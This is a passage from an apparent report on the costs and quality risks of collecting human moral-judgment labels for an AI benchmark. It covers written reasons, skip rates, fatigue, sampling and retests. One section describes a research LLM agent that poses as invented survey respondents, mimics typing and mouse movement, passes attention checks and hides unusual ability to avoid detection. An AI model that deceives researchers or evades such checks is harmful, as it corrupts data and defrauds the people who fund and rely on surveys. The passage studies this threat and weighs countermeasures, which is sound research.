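The gain in accuracy is even harder to carry over to moral items, because they have no official answers. Workers in the rationale design agreed with one another more, which is useful when a page either is or isn't relevant. In a benchmark that records how opinion divides, extra agreement is useful only if it reflects better thinking. The evidence for free-form reasons is weaker even on tasks with right answers. Kutlu and colleagues cite an experiment by Drapeau and co-authors in which workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy rose, but spending the same money on more plain labels raised it further. In another experiment they cite, by Chang and co-authors, asking for justifications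 alone did not improve accuracy. Paying $0.52 instead of $0.14 therefore makes sense only if a team values the reasons themselves, or the reflection behind them.

### Skipped answers

People skip open questions far more often than closed ones. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 open questions in its online panel. Respondents skipped about 18% of them on average, compared with 1–2% of closed questions. Effort made the biggest difference, and the median skip rate was three times as high for the most demanding questions as for the easiest. Only 3% of Democrats declined to name their preferred presidential candidate, but 52% of respondents skipped a question about what else would reduce inequality between Black and White people. Explaining a verdict one has just given is harder than naming a politician but probably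 easier than proposing new policies.

Pew's analysis of answer lengths also includes skip rates for 30 questions that everyone in a national sample received. The median skip rate was 12% for questions that asked for a short sentence and 17% for those that asked for several. These rates are slightly too low for a benchmark, because Pew counted entries such as "??" as answers. If 17% of respondents skip the question and the team needs a reason with every label, the price of a usable label rises from $0.52 to $0.62. At the highest skip rate, 52%, it would be $1.08.

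Women skipped more often than men, younger adults more often than older adults, Black and Hispanic adults more often than White adults, and people with less education more often than people with more. People on phones and tablets also skipped more often than people on computers (15% against 11%). The largest gap was between people who lean towards neither American party (31%) and supporters of either party (13%). A team that kept only labels with reasons would keep 69 of every 100 labels from non-partisans and 87 from partisans, so non-partisans' views would count for about a fifth less than they should relative to partisans' views.

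A survey can require people to enter some text before they continue, but some people will then quit, and others will type anything that lets them through. Kutlu and colleagues mention early work by Alonso in which compulsory comments led many workers to submit unhelpful text. The team could instead keep the yes-or-no answers of people who skip the written reason, but it would have little reason to call those answers reflective.

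### Reasons written by chatbots

A compulsory text box also gives people a reason to use a chatbot. Estimates of how many do so vary. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites a survey in which 34% of participants said they used language models, and an estimate of 33–46% for Mechanical Turk workers summarising texts. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to one third.

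Direct measurements on Prolific are much lower. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin recorded what respondents copied and pasted during a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, or who pasted something for every open question. On Prolific, this caught 4 of 50 people in a five-minute survey and 1 of 50 in a ten-minute version with more open questions. The 34% figure, also from Prolific, seems to describe people's general habits, so it probably includes many who use a chatbot only occasionally.

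For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who have had more chances to notice. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

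The answers flagged as AI-written in the drone survey looked thorough. The typical flagged answer about how drone operators should handle people's data had 31 words and covered four themes, while the typical answer from other respondents had 12 words and covered one. The flagged answers were also more alike, and requests to delete the data were only about a third as common in them. A team studying such answers to learn why people judge as they do would find a balanced list of considerations that few respondents had in mind.

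Flagged respondents also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other respondents. This doesn't prove that a chatbot chose their answers. By the survey's counts, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, where careless clicking was common. Only 67% of flagged respondents passed a comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, so many of them probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

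Asking for written reasons is the survey design most vulnerable to AI-written answers, because it gives respondents a task that a chatbot can do faster. Choosing yes or no takes about ten seconds, less than it takes to paste a scenario into another window and read the reply. Writing a paragraph of reasons takes over a minute, and the chatbot's version often includes a verdict. If the respondent adopts that verdict, the benchmark records a model's judgment as a human one. Showing the text box only after the respondent has chosen would protect some of the labels. But respondents would then choose without expecting to justify their choice, at least until they learned to expect the box.

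### Automated respondents

Labels collected without written reasons can also come from AI, because software can now complete a whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes on an invented person's age, education, income and politics, and keeps track of its earlier answers. It can imitate mouse movements and type with plausible mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It wrote in a simpler style when its persona had less schooling, and it usually declined tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as reciting the US Constitution.

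Completing a survey with the agent cost about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50. A session of 20 plain items in the reference case would pay about $2.50, so a fraudster could profit even when no written answers are required. Plain labels also provide less evidence of fraud, since a click contains no wording or typing to examine.

Westwood showed that such fraud is possible, but not that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent able to fill in a survey from a link may still be unable to hold an account on a platform that checks identities and monitors behaviour over time. The distinction is sound, though one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

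Two attempts to count AI agents on real platforms in 2026 reached different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like output from older scripts than from language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which correctly classified 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot test the detector.

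*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and 40% for Mechanical Turk. If 2.4% of real people fail and every agent does, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents. In a benchmark with 25 labels per item, agents would then supply about one of every 25 labels. One such label rarely changes a majority, but agents that run on similar models would tend to err in the same direction on all 5,000 items.

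### What the countermeasures cost

The cheapest precaution is to include a sentence asking people not to use AI. It takes about five seconds to read and adds less than half a cent per label in a six-item session. In the drone survey, none of the 50 Prolific respondents who saw such a request were flagged, compared with 4 of 50 who did not. This difference is encouraging but could easily be chance. Asking people at the end whether they used AI costs about five cents a session and achieves little on Prolific, where all 150 respondents said no, including the five flagged from their paste records.

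Recording keystrokes and pasted text adds no time for respondents. If a programmer took a day to set it up at $50 an hour, it would cost about a third of a cent for each of the 125,000 labels. The method misses people who retype a chatbot's answer, and it can wrongly flag people who draft their text elsewhere. Blocking copy and paste is riskier. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants might still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

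People can also read the reasons to look for suspicious ones. Reading 125,000 reasons at ten seconds each would take 347 hours, which at $16 an hour would cost over four cents a label. In the drone survey, two such readers missed some of the people whom the paste records had caught.

Survey platforms do some of the screening themselves. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company checks identities, has tested for bots since February 2026 and separately tests for AI-written text. It promises researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys on Connect. These checks make false accounts harder to obtain, but a verified person can still consult a chatbot. For work that needs more certainty, Westwood suggests recruiting people by post or interviewing them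 in person, but this would be much slower and more expensive than collecting labels online.

Teams must also decide whether to pay for answers that look AI-written. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen AI-written text, 39% rejected such submissions, but the signs of AI writing are too unreliable for rejection to be fair in every case. A careful budget therefore includes payment for these answers. If 17% of respondents leave the reason blank and the team discards 8% of the remaining answers as AI-written, the cost of a label from a six-item session rises from $0.60 to $0.79. Reading every reason raises it to about $0.84, roughly five times the price of a plain label including overhead.

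### Reasons for a random share of items

A team can cut this cost by asking for reasons on only some items, chosen at random for each respondent. If the share is *q*, the average price of a label, before overhead and discarded answers, is:

> $0.14 + *q* × $0.38

| Share of items with reasons | Average cost per label | Reasons per item | Items per 15-minute session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.18 | 2.5 | 19 |
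| 20% | $0.22 | 5 | 16 |
| 50% | $0.33 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100% | $0.52 | 25 | 6 |

If the team asks for reasons with only 20% of labels, it still collects 25,000 reasons, enough to see which considerations come up across the benchmark. But each label with a reason costs $0.52, and the average cost per label falls only because the other 80% are plain labels. Five reasons per item are too few to show how common each reason is, because an argument that one in ten people would give has a 59% chance of appearing in none of the five.

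Labels collected without written reasons might improve if respondents knew they could be asked to explain their answer to any item. Kutlu and colleagues suspected that their workers took more care because they felt accountable, which fits the finding that accuracy rose even though nobody used the excerpts. But those workers had to supply an excerpt every time. A one-in-five chance of having to write might have a weaker effect, and some respondents would surely risk answering carelessly.

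Which items require a written reason must not depend on the respondent's answer. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only when a worker judged a page relevant, but decided against it because workers might choose "not relevant" to save effort. Similarly, respondents who had to explain only a "no" on the kidney item would soon learn that answering "yes" was quicker.

If the text box is visible before people choose, random selection also lets the team compare answers to the same items with and without a request for reasons. Comparing five labels with 20 would reveal little about a single item, but comparing 25,000 with 100,000 could reveal even a small average shift towards "yes" or "no". If respondents also think harder about items without a box because they expect one soon, the comparison will understate the effect of asking for reasons.

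## How many items one respondent can answer before quality falls

In the reference case, the consent form, instructions and demographic questions add about $0.52 to the cost of each session. Longer sessions spread this cost over more items, but respondents get tired and may leave the survey, skip questions, or answer less carefully.

### How researchers measure fatigue

Researchers can easily measure the break-off rate, which is the share of people who start a survey but don't finish it, and item non-response, which is the share of questions that people leave blank. Length can also put people off before they start. *Surely Shorter is Better* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak in which 75% of people started a web survey announced as taking 10 minutes, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Sandelin (2022) cites several studies in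 which length didn't affect participation if the researchers didn't announce it.

Careless answers are hard to spot. Speed is one sign, but people also speed up as they learn a task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers who judged whether statements were true spent much longer on the first statements than on the last. They also searched for evidence less as they went on, which could mean they were tired, bored or better at searching.

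Answers may also become more uniform. To check for this, researchers look for long runs of the same answer or calculate how much a person's ratings vary. Runs are a weak signal on yes-or-no items, because an attentive respondent who says "yes" to half of them has a 46% chance of giving five identical answers in a row in a 20-item session.

Tired people may also simplify their decisions. On the kidney item, they might compare only Maria's and Peter's waiting times. Researchers can detect this by varying the features at random and estimating how strongly each one affects the answers. *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* used this approach and found that people considered fewer features when the scenarios were more complex.

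A more direct check is to repeat some items without telling the respondent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, hid 80 repeats among the items that two annotators labelled. One annotator gave the same label as before on 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other did so on 67. Repeats cost as much as new items, so a benchmark team would probably include only one or two per session.

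### Long questionnaires

Hanson and colleagues tested the effect of questionnaire length in the European Social Survey, a survey of attitudes that interviewers used to conduct in people's homes. In 2021, they invited people from 4,000 Austrian households to complete it themselves, online or on paper. Half received the full 274 questions, announced as taking 50 minutes, and half received a version with 182 questions, announced as taking 35. Both versions took about ten minutes longer than announced.

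| | 35-minute version | 50-minute version |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 38% | 34% |
| Online break-off | 13% | 12% |
| Average skips on 121 shared questions | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Variation in answers to 21 questions on personal values | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Slightly fewer people responded to the longer version, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Those who did respond answered about as well as people given the shorter version. But even the shorter version took most people about 45 minutes, so if respondents became careless after 20 minutes, both groups would be affected equally and the comparison would not reveal it.

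Interviews in Liberia and Malawi gave a much less reassuring result. *Exhaustive or Exhausting* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with about 5,600 people on their household finances, in sessions that averaged two and a half hours. The researchers shuffled three blocks of questions, so some people got the same question up to half an hour earlier than others. From those differences, they estimated that asking a question an hour later shortened most of the lists that respondents had to come up with themselves, such as the money transfers they had given, by 26% to 64%. When the interviewer read out a fixed list of about 35 foods and asked about each, the estimated drop in the number of foods reported was 12%.

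Fatigue can set in sooner than that. Jeong and colleagues found similar effects in phone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes, even though the respondents had already completed many rounds. They also cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which asking about food 15 minutes later reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8–17%. But another experiment they cite found no effect of question order among farmers in Kenya.

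### Many similar judgments in a row

A value benchmark asks for the same kind of judgment repeatedly, so experiments with repeated judgments are a closer guide. In 2015, political scientists asked 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk and 1,613 members of a commercial survey panel to choose between two invented presidential candidates 30 times. Each candidate had 4 to 20 features, always including education and party. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, a candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 19 points to 15 and then 14. Most of the decline came after a single choice, too early for fatigue to explain it. Almost nobody dropped out, and the panel members showed the same stability.

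Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues (2011), in *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples*, studied moral judgments by asking 1,634 people in Germany to rate whether the earnings of fictional employees were fair. Each person rated 10, 20 or 30 employees, described by 5, 8 or 12 features, with both numbers assigned at random. The researchers measured consistency by how closely a person's ratings matched those predicted from the features.

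People who rated 10 or 20 employees were about equally consistent whether the descriptions were short or long. Among those who rated 30, people given 12-feature descriptions were less consistent than people given five-feature ones. Consistency in the 30-employee group improved until about the twelfth description, then worsened until the twenty-third and recovered near the end. In this group, people with the least schooling were also less consistent. These effects were modest, and together the design and the respondents' characteristics explained only about 5% of the variation. Only 17 people dropped out during the ratings.

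The results of these two experiments differ after 20 judgments, and task difficulty explains only part of the difference. Some American respondents saw 20 features per candidate, more than anyone in the German study. But they were choosing between politicians, a familiar task, and most took surveys regularly. The Germans came from the general population and had to rate each salary on an 11-point scale.

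Difficulty better explains the large effects in Liberia and Malawi. Listing every transfer takes memory and effort, and a respondent who leaves one out also avoids the follow-up questions about it. Neither answer to a yes-or-no item about a kidney saves time, since both take one click. Jeong and colleagues didn't assign question types at random, so their comparison of open and fixed lists can't establish that difficulty is the cause. Still, it suggests that written reasons will get worse sooner than labels, because a tired respondent can save time by writing less.

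The kidney item contains eight facts, four per patient, which is in the middle of the German range. A session of about 20 such items therefore looks reasonably safe. Thirty might be fine for experienced workers, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Annotators who work for hours or weeks

Professional annotators handle far more items than survey respondents, and their records show the effects of both practice and fatigue. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than a million answers from 94 annotators to simple questions about street images, such as whether an object was a human being. The annotators spent about a second on each answer. As they worked without a break, their disagreement with the majority first fell and later rose, with the low point of the fitted curve at about an hour and a half. In a second dataset, with 18 annotators, this pattern disappeared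 once the researchers allowed for differences between workers and between images.

Quality seems to be worse in much longer campaigns. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. They also gave longer runs of the same label. They worked faster over time, but they sped up most while agreement was still high, so discarding fast answers would have missed the problem.

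Fatigue may not be the main cause of that decline. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. The students who labelled tweets in the same minute may also have been sitting together and comparing notes, which would have inflated the early agreement.

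A benchmark with thousands of respondents can avoid such campaigns. Its sessions last minutes, so the survey experiments are more relevant to its design than these studies are.

### Items per session

Under Pew Research Center's 15-minute cap of 85 points, the reference case allows 28 plain items, 9 items that each have a 300-word briefing, or 7 items with two or three sentences of reasons. These figures exclude the overhead, but the table includes it and also covers a 30-minute session.

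| Design | Items in 15 minutes | Items in 30 minutes | Saving per label from the longer session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 24 | 53 | $0.01 |
| Briefing shared by ten items | 20 | 40 | $0.01 |
| Own briefing for each item | 8 | 17 | $0.03 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 6 | 14 | $0.05 |

A longer session saves only 7–8% of the price of a label in each design, because overhead is already a minor cost at 15 minutes. If about one in seven of the extra answers is too careless to use, the longer session saves nothing. The saving is largest when respondents give written reasons, but fatigue is also likely to reduce quality the most in that design.

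Thirty minutes would also be longer than many panel members like. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) asked members of two German online panels how long surveys should be. According to Hanson and colleagues, the ideal length was 10 to 15 minutes and the maximum was 20 to 28.

Paid workers will often accept more items, because they earn more from a longer session. *Beyond Literacy* (2026), a study of how well people read charts, had a budget of €15,000 and collected valid responses from 1,083 people to a 32-item survey planned to last an hour. Researchers can therefore buy an hour of people's time, but these respondents may still have hurried through the last items. The candidate experiment is better evidence of whether respondents stay careful, and in it the panel members kept up the quality of their answers as well as the Mechanical Turk workers did.

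Hard tasks can also lead paid workers to quit early. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) offered crowd workers up to 50 judgments per session, and about half of those who started finished all five pages. More workers left before finishing in the rounds where workers got more test questions wrong. Some of the 711 workers failed the entry test or later checks, so fatigue or boredom doesn't explain every early exit.

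A sensible starting point is 20 to 24 plain items per session, eight items with their own briefings, or six with written reasons. A pilot could then compare 15-minute and 30-minute sessions on the team's own items. If the software shuffles the order for each respondent, the team can also compare early and late answers at no extra cost. With 20-item sessions, the full benchmark would produce 31,250 plain labels from the first five positions and as many from the last five. That would be enough to show clearly any difference in skipped items, speed or the share of "yes" answers, although a change in speed alone could be due to practice.

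### Dividing the benchmark among respondents

At 32 seconds an item, one person would need about 44 hours to answer all 5,000 plain items. Researchers can instead give each respondent a small random subset, a method called matrix sampling or a split questionnaire. Sauer and colleagues did this with 240 descriptions. Each respondent rated at most 30, and each description received over 100 ratings on average, spread across its short, medium and long versions.

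With *K* labels per item, the number of sessions is:

> sessions = items × *K* ÷ items per session

The reference case needs 5,000 × 25 = 125,000 judgments. An informed survey with a separate briefing for each item, at eight items per session, would take 15,625 sessions, or about 16,450 if 95% of sessions are usable. Before discards, plain labels would take about 5,200 sessions at 24 items each, and written reasons about 20,800 at six items each.

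The software can give every item the same number of labels by shuffling all 5,000 items, cutting the list into 625 sets of eight, and repeating this 25 times. That produces 15,625 sets, with each item in exactly 25 of them. If the software instead picked eight items independently for each session, items would still get 25 labels on average, but around 60 of them would get fewer than 15. When a respondent leaves or fails the attention checks, the software gives the same set to someone else. Respondents can take more than one session, as long as the software never shows them the same item twice.

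Reshuffling also prevents fatigue from distorting comparisons between topics. If every respondent saw the medical items first and the family disputes last, the effects of tiredness could be mistaken for a difference in how people judge the two. A random order makes tiredness affect both about equally. Very long sessions can still be a problem, because fatigue can shift the overall level of the answers, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out.

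Matrix sampling makes it harder to study how one person's judgments relate to each other. In the eight-item example, any two items have only about a 3.5% chance of sharing a respondent. To learn whether people who support giving Maria the kidney also favour the young in other dilemmas, a team could give everyone the kidney item and use the other seven places for the rest of the benchmark. This would raise the number of sessions from 15,625 to nearly 17,900.

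Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily make more people take part. Hanson and colleagues describe a test in the European Values Study, another large survey of attitudes, in which full and split questionnaires had similar response rates. They also cite an experiment by Peytchev and co-authors that divided a 30-minute survey into two 15-minute parts for the same people to complete separately. The single survey had a higher response rate than the two parts combined. For a benchmark that needs only one answer per person to each item, recruiting more people for short sessions is therefore safer than relying on the same people to come back.

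## Delayed retests: repeat payments and respondents who do not return

A delayed retest depends on respondents coming back. It needs no briefing or text box, so it costs almost nothing to prepare. But the team pays returning respondents for both answers, and also pays for first answers from those who don't return.

### The price of a completed pair

Suppose an answer costs *c*₁ in the first session and *c*₂ in the second, and a share *r* of respondents return. For each answer in the first session, the team spends *c*₁ plus an average of *r* × *c*₂, and gets *r* completed pairs. The cost of one pair is therefore:

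> (*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂) ÷ *r* = *c*₁/*r* + *c*₂

Retention affects only the first term, because respondents are not paid for sessions they skip. Prolific's *How do I set up a longitudinal / multi-part study?* tells researchers to set up each session as a separate study with its own reward.

Both answers in the table have the reference case's base price of $0.14. The column with overhead assumes 20-item sessions in which returning respondents reread the instructions but skip the demographic questions.

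| Retention | Cost per pair | Cost per pair with overhead | First sessions needed for 125,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.30 | $0.34 | 6,900 |
| 70% | $0.34 | $0.39 | 8,900 |
| 50% | $0.42 | $0.49 | 12,500 |

Even at 50% retention, a test-retest pair has a lower base price than a single label with two or three sentences of reasons, which is $0.52. Careless answers matter slightly more than usual because one bad answer makes the whole pair unusable. If 95% of answers are usable in each session and the team invites back only people who passed the checks, a pair at 70% retention costs $0.43 with overhead.

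Answers from respondents who do not return can still be used as single labels. At 70% retention, collecting 125,000 pairs also yields about 53,600 of these answers, which would have cost around $7,600 to buy separately.

### How many people return

The best experiment on retention comes from Prolific. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* reports on 1,798 people invited to five sessions. The experiment varied the gap between sessions (one, two or four weeks) and the pay (£6 an hour, £9 an hour, or £9 an hour plus a bonus for finishing). With one-week gaps, 80% of people completed all five sessions, compared with 50% with four-week gaps. Pay had no significant effect on retention.

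According to Prolific, its in-house scientists wrote the paper. The company sells this kind of study, so it has an interest in high retention figures. It has no obvious interest in the result on pay, since its fee is a percentage of what participants earn.

A retest needs only one return visit, so its retention should be higher than these five-session figures. If the same share of people dropped out at each of the four gaps, about 95% would return after one week and 84% after four weeks. Two other Prolific studies fit this estimate fairly well. In *A multisample demonstration of using the Prolific platform for repeated assessment*, 377 of 429 people (88%) returned after two weeks. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* (2019), 254 of 331 (77%) returned after about a year.

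Retention elsewhere has often been lower. Chandler, Litman and Robinson, in *Using Mechanical Turk to Collect Longitudinal Data*, analysed 176 follow-up tasks on Mechanical Turk and found average retention of 66%. Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Attrition in Phone-based Panel Surveys*, list retention rates from many political science studies. One Mechanical Turk study kept 76% of its respondents after one week, 69% after two and 60% after four. A British survey by the polling company YouGov kept 80% after four weeks. Retention also varies between studies with the same platform and gap. Two Mechanical Turk studies in the same article kept 86% and 59% after one month.

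The reference case would require 6,250 first sessions of 20 items if everyone returned, about 7,100 at 88% retention, 8,100 at 77% and 9,500 at 66%. In *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies*, an article for Prolific, Jones (2026) recommends a pilot with 50 to 100 people to estimate the retention rate.

Higher pay is a poor way to improve retention. Jones reports that raising the effective hourly rate by 80% changed retention by less than three percentage points. If such a raise lifted retention from 80% to 83%, the price of a pair would rise from $0.32 to $0.56. Much larger bonuses might work better, as Jones notes, but dropouts add less than four cents to the price of a pair at 80% retention, so a bonus would have to cost less than that per pair to save money.

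The gap between sessions also has little effect on the price. If 95% of people return after one week and 84% after four weeks, the longer gap adds two cents per pair. So a team can choose the gap mainly to suit its research question, for instance by waiting long enough for people to forget their earlier answers.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In two kidney experiments, Boerstler and colleagues asked people on Prolific to repeat moral choices over ten sessions, with 60 choices in each. They recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for the other, but only 57% of the first group and 35% of the second answered all 600 questions. If people left at a steady rate, the groups lost 6% and 11% of their remaining members between one session and the next.

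Six of the choices appeared in every session. In the larger experiment, nearly everyone agreed on three of them, and individuals gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the other three, opinion was divided and people gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time. A simple retest would find a change more often than the remaining 12–14%, because either of the two answers could be the unusual one. Given how much people varied, the same person's two answers to a divisive question would differ about a fifth of the time.

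People also took longer over their unusual answers (a median of 8 seconds) than their usual ones (6 seconds). This fits the finding that their answers were least stable when the patients seemed about equally deserving by their own standards. So the changes don't look like careless clicking, although someone who finds two patients equally deserving may simply pick one.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. They planned five sessions of 60 choices, which took 22 minutes on average, with about 45 hours between sessions. They paid $12 an hour, the same as in the reference case.

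| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Took part | 1,410 |
| Remained after attention checks | 1,227 |
| Completed at least three sessions | 404 |
| Completed at least four sessions | 318 |
| Completed all five | 132 |

Only 11% of those who passed the checks completed all five sessions, which works out to losing more than 40% of people at each gap between sessions. Some of this loss occurred because the researchers discarded any session with a failed attention check. The long sessions may have discouraged people from returning, but the sessions in the Boerstler experiments had just as many choices, so where the respondents were recruited probably mattered too.

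At the reference rate of $16 an hour, five 22-minute sessions cost $29 per person. But the 1,227 people completed at least 2,485 valid sessions in total, and paying for those would cost $110 for each person who finished all five. The team used the data from everyone with at least three sessions, so the cost per person whose data was used would be lower.

Keswani and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. The rate was lowest when almost every feature favoured the same patient and higher when the features favoured different patients.

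The researchers also used each person's 60 answers per session to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, such as years on the waiting list or number of children. About half the people (196 of 404) came to rely more on the feature they already considered most important. Someone who began by weighing waiting time, children and life expectancy might end up deciding almost entirely on life expectancy. Another 153 people kept using many features but changed the weights from session to session, and their answers to the repeated questions were also relatively unstable.

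People's rules may have become simpler because they had worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or because they were tired of reading cases about kidney patients, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had recorded the choices but not the reasons for each change.

### What the second answer adds

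Suppose 15 of 25 respondents accept the committee's decision to give Maria the kidney, and two weeks later 15 of the same 25 accept it. They could be the same 15 people, which would suggest a firm division of opinion. Or five people could have switched from "yes" to "no" and five others from "no" to "yes". If the benchmark's respondents were asked only once, the result would be 60% in both cases.

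Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable answers and decision rules than for those with the most stable ones. Without a retest, a benchmark team could blame a model for failing to predict answers that respondents wouldn't repeat.

People's judgments can seem more stable on a yes-or-no question than on a rating scale, because a yes-or-no question would register only changes large enough to switch the answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people rate dilemmas about sacrificing some to save others in three sessions, six to eight days apart. Their summary in Imperfect Cognitions, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), gives a correlation of 0.66 between the first two sessions. On average, 49% of ratings changed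 at least slightly, but only 14% changed enough that the person made a judgment in one session and not in the other.

None of this proves that people reflected between sessions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared these dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found similar stability in all three. When judgments changed, the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to call the second answer "reflective" just because it came later.

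If people changed their answer in 14% of pairs, keeping only repeated answers would raise the price of each from $0.34 to $0.40. However, this rule would mostly remove undecided people, so the remaining labels would make the public look more certain than it is.

Asking people why they changed their minds seems more useful. At the end of the second session, the software could show respondents each item on which their answer had changed and ask them to explain why in two or three sentences. If 14% of answers changed, this would add about seven cents per pair, including pay for the time spent rereading the scenario. Keeping these questions until the end would stop people from learning, while still answering, that a changed answer means more writing. But respondents could still invent a reason for a change that had none.

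### Whether dropouts are different

People who return differ from those who drop out. In the Prolific experiment, experience on the platform was the strongest predictor of who would finish. Jones reports that each additional 1,000 approved submissions was associated with 23% higher odds of completing every session. In the year-long study, women and older people were more likely to return. Most of the people who did not return had left Prolific altogether. Of the 262 who were still active, 97% took the second survey.

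These differences affect a benchmark only if dropouts also judge the items differently. If a share *r* of people return, restricting the data to completed pairs shifts the percentage of "yes" answers by:

> (1 − *r*) × (percentage of "yes" among returners − percentage of "yes" among dropouts)

Suppose 60% of returners but 50% of dropouts approve of giving Maria the kidney. At 70% retention, the completed pairs would overstate approval by three percentage points, and at 90% by one point. The team can check for free whether the two groups differ, because it already has first answers from both.

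A delayed retest can't show whether the people who dropped out would have changed their answers more often than those who returned. People who find the choices tedious may be more likely to leave and less consistent while they stay, so the measured stability is probably somewhat too high. Recruiting only experienced participants would improve retention, but it would make the sample less typical from the start, and Jones warns that such people are less naive about research.

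### Retesting a random share

A team that mainly wants to know how far it can trust its labels doesn't need to retest all of them. If the first answers are going into the benchmark anyway, a dropout costs nothing extra, and each completed retest adds only the price of one more answer. For a completed retest of a share *q* of labels, the average base price per label is:

> $0.14 × (1 + *q*)

Retesting 20% of labels raises the price per label from $0.14 to $0.17. If 70% of invited respondents return, the team would have to invite back 29% of its respondents to reach that share. It would end up with 25,000 pairs of original and repeat labels, which is plenty for estimating the benchmark's average stability or comparing the stability of medical items with that of family disputes.

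But spreading the retests over all 5,000 items gives only five pairs per item, too few to tell whether a particular item is stable. For the same cost, the team could instead collect 25 pairs for each of 1,000 randomly chosen items.

The team could also focus retests on items that divide people. Boerstler and colleagues found almost no changed answers where nearly everyone agreed, so retesting such items mostly wastes money. In *MoCa*, almost half of the moral stories split respondents nearly evenly. If a benchmark had the same share of divisive items and the team retested only those, the average price would be about $0.21 per label. Retesting a small random sample of the other items would show whether their answers really were stable.

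Both kidney studies used partial retests, in which only six of the 60 comparisons stayed the same across sessions and the rest were mostly new. A benchmark team could likewise give returning respondents four old items and 16 new ones. The new items would make the old ones harder to recognise, and the session's overhead would be spread over all 20 items.

### When asking twice saves money

Repeated questions can reduce the cost of a study that measures change. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, compare ways to test whether something, such as a visit from a political canvasser, changes people's opinions. A survey before the visit lets researchers account for people's existing opinions. It also shows who is willing to answer, so canvassers don't spend time visiting people who won't answer surveys.

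In one example, combining a first survey with three other improvements cuts the cost of a study from over $1 million to about $20,000. Most of that saving wouldn't carry over to a benchmark, because researchers who use Prolific don't have to send anyone to respondents' doors.

A benchmark team would face a smaller version of the same choice if it wanted to test whether a briefing changes people's answers. It could ask everyone once and give half of them the briefing. Or it could collect plain answers first and introduce the briefing for half of the people who return. If all answers cost the same, the equations in Broockman and colleagues reduce to a simple ratio of the two designs' costs at equal precision:

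> cost with a first survey ÷ cost without one = (1 − ρ²) × (1 + 1/*r*)

ρ is the correlation between people's answers in the two sessions. When ρ is high, first answers predict second answers well, so the team needs fewer people. The price of the extra answers also matters. If 70% of people return, the two-session design is cheaper only if ρ is above 0.77.

| Correlation (ρ) | Where the figure comes from | Cost relative to asking once |
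|---|---|---|
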